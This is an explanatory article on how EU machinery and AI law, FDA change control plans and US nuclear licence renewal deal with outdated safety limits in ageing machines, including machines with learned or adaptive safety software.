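Anyone who makes a substantial modification legally becomes the manufacturer of the modified machine. They must assess its risks, prepare technical documentation and declare, on their sole responsibility, that it complies. Only non-professionals who modify a machine for their own use are exempt. If the change affects only one machine in a production line, the duties cover only that machine.

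The new manufacturer often assesses the machine itself, without independent re-certification. It does this for machines outside the Regulation's list of higher-risk products. For some listed products, such as metal presses that workers load by hand, it may do so only if it follows technical rules that the EU has formally recognised for this purpose (harmonised standards or common specifications) and these cover all the relevant requirements. Otherwise, it needs a notified body, an independent organisation that a national authority has designated to assess products.

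An owner could therefore make a substantial modification to an ordinary machine without any outsider checking it beforehand. The authorities can ask for the documentation later, but by then the machine may have been running for years.

### Who must notice wear?

The Machinery Regulation mainly governs the design and supply of machines. It requires machines to be safe when people install, maintain and use them properly, and lets member states set the rules for protecting workers during use. Those rules make employers mostly responsible for noticing wear. Under a 2009 EU directive on work equipment, employers must maintain equipment throughout its working life. If deterioration could make it dangerous, they must also arrange periodic inspections and, where appropriate, tests.

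Safety duties are less clearly divided when the owner is not the employer, for instance when a company leases vehicles to a warehouse. *Transformation of machinery* (2024), guidance from the Dutch industry association FME, describes the duties of manufacturers and employers as relatively explicit, but those of owners in general as less so. A lease should therefore specify who tests the brakes and who may change the numbers in the filter.

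Where applicable, manufacturers must make it possible for users to test a machine's safety functions. They must supply any special equipment needed and describe the test procedure where appropriate. The instructions must also explain how to keep the machine safe and fit for its purpose throughout its life. For the vehicle, a useful manual would give the load, speed and number of stops for a brake test, and the deceleration at which the filter's number is no longer valid.

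A manufacturer may also have to act if wear reveals a mistake in the design. In the earlier fleet of 100 vehicles, about 16 had lost more braking force than the manufacturer had allowed for. If the manufacturer learns this, it could have reason to believe the vehicles never met the requirements, and would then have to correct, withdraw or recall them. But it may not learn this unless owners report their brake tests. The Regulation requires manufacturers to test samples of products already on the market only when they consider testing appropriate to the risk.

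### Safety functions that learn

European Union rules require a notified body, an outside assessor, to assess any safety component that uses machine learning and has "fully or partially self-evolving" behaviour. The requirement covers components sold separately and systems built into a machine. In the preamble to the rules, the EU justifies this stricter treatment by citing the systems' dependence on data, opacity, autonomy and connectivity. A machine doesn't need its own outside assessment merely because it contains a component that has already passed one.

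The wording is unclear about a common case, in which a manufacturer trains a neural network in the factory and then freezes it so that it cannot learn in service. The preamble exempts software that cannot learn or evolve and that programmers wrote only to carry out certain automated functions. A frozen network cannot learn or evolve, but nobody wrote its behaviour line by line. Whether the exemption covers it determines whether a notified body must assess a frozen network that decides when to brake.

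It is also unclear whether adaptive filters count as machine learning. Feng and colleagues' filter for trains changes its bounds during operation, using ordinary statistics and a proved formula. A manufacturer could argue that this isn't machine learning, while an authority might reply that the filter's behaviour evolves with data.

The Regulation requires manufacturers to establish the limits of every machine's safety functions in their risk assessment. They must also prevent operators or the machine itself from changing settings or rules where this could lead to a hazard. This seems to allow software to tighten a limit within a range that people have already reviewed. It would be harder to defend a program that changed the vehicle's filter but not its scanner, or one that loosened a limit because of a drifting sensor. The same provision sets no date for rechecking the limits as the machine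 wears.

Some record-keeping requirements could help an investigator find out who changed a limit. The machine must collect evidence of changes to its safety-critical software or configuration, and its log must cover each new version of the safety software for five years after installation. For self-evolving machines, data on safety decisions need only be available for one year, which is too short to track slow wear. If brakes weaken over three years, the data from when they were new may be gone, so an owner who wants a fixed baseline has to keep those measurements separately. The law requires these records only so that authorities can check compliance.

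The European Commission is preparing a guide to the Regulation that may settle some of these questions. According to draft minutes of an April 2026 meeting of the EU's Machinery Expert Group (MEG, 2026), AI was one of the subjects still in preparation, and participants asked whether the guide could impose binding requirements. IBF Solutions, a machinery safety consultancy, expects the guide to be published in the last quarter of 2026. Only draft chapters are available so far, and their content may change.

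### The AI Act and changes planned in advance

Under the EU's AI Act of 2024, a high-risk AI system needs a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification. For systems that continue to learn in use, a change doesn't count as a substantial modification if the provider (the company that develops the system or puts its name on it) determined the change at the time of the first assessment and described it in the technical documentation.

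Suppose a provider's documentation describes how a learned pressure controller will adjust as a valve ages and closes more slowly, up to a closing time of 4 seconds. The controller can then adjust to a closing time of 3 seconds without a new assessment. If the closing time reaches 5 seconds, the documentation doesn't cover the change, and the provider has to work out whether the adjustment affects compliance or changes the system's purpose.

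The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), part of a package called the Digital Omnibus, amended the AI Act in July 2026. It left this rule in place but postponed the duties for high-risk systems, which now apply from these dates:

| Type of high-risk system | Date |
|---|---|
| Systems for sensitive uses that the Act lists, such as running critical infrastructure | 2 December 2027 |
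| Systems in products that EU safety law already covers, such as pressure equipment | 2 August 2028 |

The amendment also moved machinery to a different part of the AI Act, where most of the Act's duties do not apply directly. EUROGIP's explainer *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* concludes that machinery manufacturers will in principle not need a separate assessment under the AI Act. Instead, the Commission must add requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028.

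The new requirements must reflect the AI Act's rules on matters such as risk management, data quality, human oversight and monitoring after sale. The monitoring rules require providers to collect data on a system's performance throughout its life. This could make a manufacturer responsible for noticing some outdated limits that only an employer would find today.

The list does not include the AI Act article that exempts pre-determined changes. Machinery manufacturers may not need that exemption, because the Machinery Regulation's definition of "substantial modification" excludes changes that the manufacturer foresaw or planned. According to the regulation's preamble, their original risk assessment should also cover software updates that they foresee. But the definition doesn't specify how precisely a manufacturer must describe a change for it to count as planned. A statement such as "the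 braking limit may be updated" describes a planned change, but too vaguely for an assessor to check.

*Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, an opinion article in Social Europe, criticises the move because it leaves machinery without equivalent AI-specific rules until 2028. Its example is a forklift whose AI fails to recognise a person and never applies the emergency brake. The criticism is right about matters such as data quality, for which the AI Act has detailed requirements. But the requirements for notified bodies, fixed limits and records will already apply to learning systems in machinery from January 2027.

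The article also warns that a narrower definition of a safety component could exclude AI-supported braking. The 2026 definition still includes components intended to prevent injuries, so it covers an emergency brake like the forklift's. Whether it covers a learned driving controller is less certain. A system is a safety component if its failure would endanger people, but not if it only optimises performance. A manufacturer might argue that its controller can't endanger anyone because a safety filter corrects every mistake, but a filter can't be relied on to do that if its numbers are out of date.

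### A worked model from medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has the most developed system for approving changes in advance. A manufacturer normally needs the agency's permission before significantly changing a medical device. Since December 2022, US law has allowed the FDA to approve a predetermined change control plan together with the device. The manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without applying again.

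FDA guidance from December 2024 on devices that use AI divides such a plan into three parts. The table applies them to software that looks for bleeding in brain scans, with invented figures, and to the warehouse vehicle, which the FDA does not regulate:

| Part of the plan | Brain scan software | Warehouse vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications: what may change, and how far | Retraining for two more makes of scanner | Any assumed deceleration from 5.0 down to 4.0 metres per second squared |
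| Modification protocol: how to make and test the change | Test on scans not used in training, and release only if the software finds at least 90 percent of bleeds | Make 16 fully loaded stops, subtract the allowances, and update all four dependent numbers while the vehicle is parked |
| Impact assessment: benefits, risks and how to control the risks | The software may raise more false alarms on the old scanners | The longer protective field may touch shelves in corners |

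The FDA approves the method and the boundaries before it knows the result. If the retrained software finds only 88 percent of the bleeds, the manufacturer cannot release it under the plan. If the vehicle's brakes can reliably deliver only 3.9, the owner would have to park it or seek a new approval.

The FDA's system provides an independent review of planned changes, whereas for many machines under the Machinery Regulation, only the manufacturer assesses them. But it requires more work before the sale, when the manufacturer knows least about how the device will age. A plan for brake wear would need evidence from worn brakes, for example from vehicles that the manufacturer had deliberately aged in tests.

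The plan also belongs to the manufacturer. A hospital that finds the brain scan software performing badly can report it or stop using it, but can't retrain it under the plan. The FDA model was designed mainly for software improvements, and it doesn't require anyone to measure the physical condition of a machine.

### A licence that runs out

In the systems described so far, a permission stays valid until somebody changes the machine or finds a fault, but a US nuclear power plant's licence has an end date. The first licence lasts up to 40 years, and the NRC can renew it for up to 20 years at a time. The renewal rules described here are those in force in 2025, and details may change because the US president ordered a wide revision of the NRC's regulations in May of that year.

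To renew a licence, the operator must first list the structures and components that matter to safety, are passive and have no fixed replacement date. Passive parts, such as pipes, vessels and pump casings, work without moving. The operator must then show how it will manage ageing so that each listed part can still perform its function throughout the new term. For a pipe, the evidence might include past wall measurements, the expected corrosion rate and a schedule for future inspections.

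This review does not cover moving parts such as motors, because ordinary tests and maintenance are more likely to reveal their wear. Likewise, tests and maintenance are more likely to reveal wear in the press brake than in the corroded pipe at Richmond. But this is a good reason to exclude moving parts only if the tests measure their performance.

The operator must also find every safety calculation that assumed a limited operating life, usually 40 years. For each one, it must show that the calculation is still valid for the longer period, extend the calculation to the end of that period, or show that it will manage the ageing in another way.

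Suppose a calculation shows that a vessel can withstand 200 cycles of heating and cooling. At one plant, the vessel has gone through 90 cycles in 30 years. At the same rate it will reach 180 after 60 years, so the old calculation is still valid. At a second plant, the vessel has gone through 120 cycles in 30 years and would reach 240 after 60. The engineers there can try to prove that the vessel withstands 240 cycles, or they can count the cycles and inspect, repair or replace the vessel before the count reaches 200, in about year 50.

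Of the three systems, only this one requires owners to search systematically for outdated assumptions. An owner of ageing machines could do the same with little effort by listing every age-dependent value in the safety rules, along with the date or number of uses at which it stops being valid.

Some parts can wear out in months, so an end date 20 years away would be a poor safeguard on its own. Operators also have to test equipment and update certain limits, including the pressure and temperature limits for the reactor vessel, during the licence term. And if an operator applies for renewal early enough, the old licence remains in force until the NRC decides, even if that is after the end date.

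### When the manufacturer no longer supports the machine

The three systems give the tasks to different people:

| | EU machinery | FDA change plan | US nuclear plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must notice an outdated limit? | Mainly the employer | Mainly the manufacturer | The operator, with NRC inspectors checking its work |
| Who may change it? | The owner or employer, who takes on a manufacturer's duties if the modification is substantial | The manufacturer, within the plan | The operator, with NRC approval if the limit is part of the licence |

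These arrangements matter most when a machine is still in use but its manufacturer has lost interest in it. Under the Machinery Regulation, manufacturers must keep technical documentation for the authorities, rather than for owners, for at least ten years after the sale. The instructions must stay online for the machine's expected lifetime or ten years, whichever is longer. Neither duty helps much if the manufacturer has closed.

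Suppose the warehouse vehicle is 15 years old, its manufacturer has gone bankrupt, and nobody knows how the original engineers arrived at 5 metres per second squared. The owner can still set a new limit by measuring the vehicle's present deceleration. It is much harder to find out where else the software uses the old number, or whether the software's proof of safety still holds. An owner who expects to keep a machine for a long time should therefore ask for this information in the purchase contract.

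Spare parts may also need a new assessment. The Machinery Regulation exempts safety components that the original manufacturer supplies to replace identical ones. If another company makes a safety component and sells it separately, that company has to show that the component complies. The owner then has to check whether the part behaves like the old one. A replacement valve that applies the brake a tenth of a second later can meet every requirement for valves and still lengthen the vehicle's braking distance, which makes the old figure wrong.

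For AI systems still directly under the AI Act, the 2026 amendment strengthened the position of a company that takes over a provider's responsibilities, for instance by substantially modifying a system. The original provider must give the new one enough documentation to assess compliance, tell it about known limitations and ways the system can fail, and allow technical access for testing. Providers who clearly specified that their system was not to become a high-risk one are exempt. The Commission does not have to reflect the article containing these duties in the machinery rules, so the owner of a warehouse vehicle may not get the same help. The help is also unavailable if the original provider no longer exists.

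When a manufacturer stops making changes to a medical device under an approved plan, another company can take over. If that company significantly changes the device's performance or safety specifications, under US rules it counts as a remanufacturer and has a manufacturer's duties. Hospitals can keep using the device unchanged, although its performance may decline as patients and scanners change.

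A nuclear operator is clearly responsible for safety, even if its suppliers no longer exist. When no supplier offers a replacement under a nuclear quality programme, the operator can buy an ordinary industrial part and have it inspected and tested to show that it can perform the safety function. This process is slow and expensive.

### Technical guidance on AI in safety functions

Laws set the goals, and engineers usually rely on technical standards to meet them. One such standard, IEC 61508, is meant for systems whose behaviour designers can specify and check. In January 2024, ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report on using AI in or near safety functions. It distinguishes between AI that performs a safety function, AI that could affect one indirectly, and AI separated well enough to have no effect. A learned controller behind a safety filter can belong in the last group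 only if the filter still works for the machine in its current condition.

Technical reports contain no requirements, so ISO and IEC are developing ISO/IEC TS 22440, a three-part technical specification with requirements, guidance and examples. It was still a draft in 2025, and engineers should check its status and edition before citing it in a contract or safety case.

Even after the specification is published, following it would not by itself establish that a machine meets EU law. Only harmonised standards or common specifications give a machine that follows them a legal presumption of conformity. Until such standards or specifications cover high-risk AI in machinery, the 2026 amendment lets manufacturers use the ones for the AI Act instead, once they are available.
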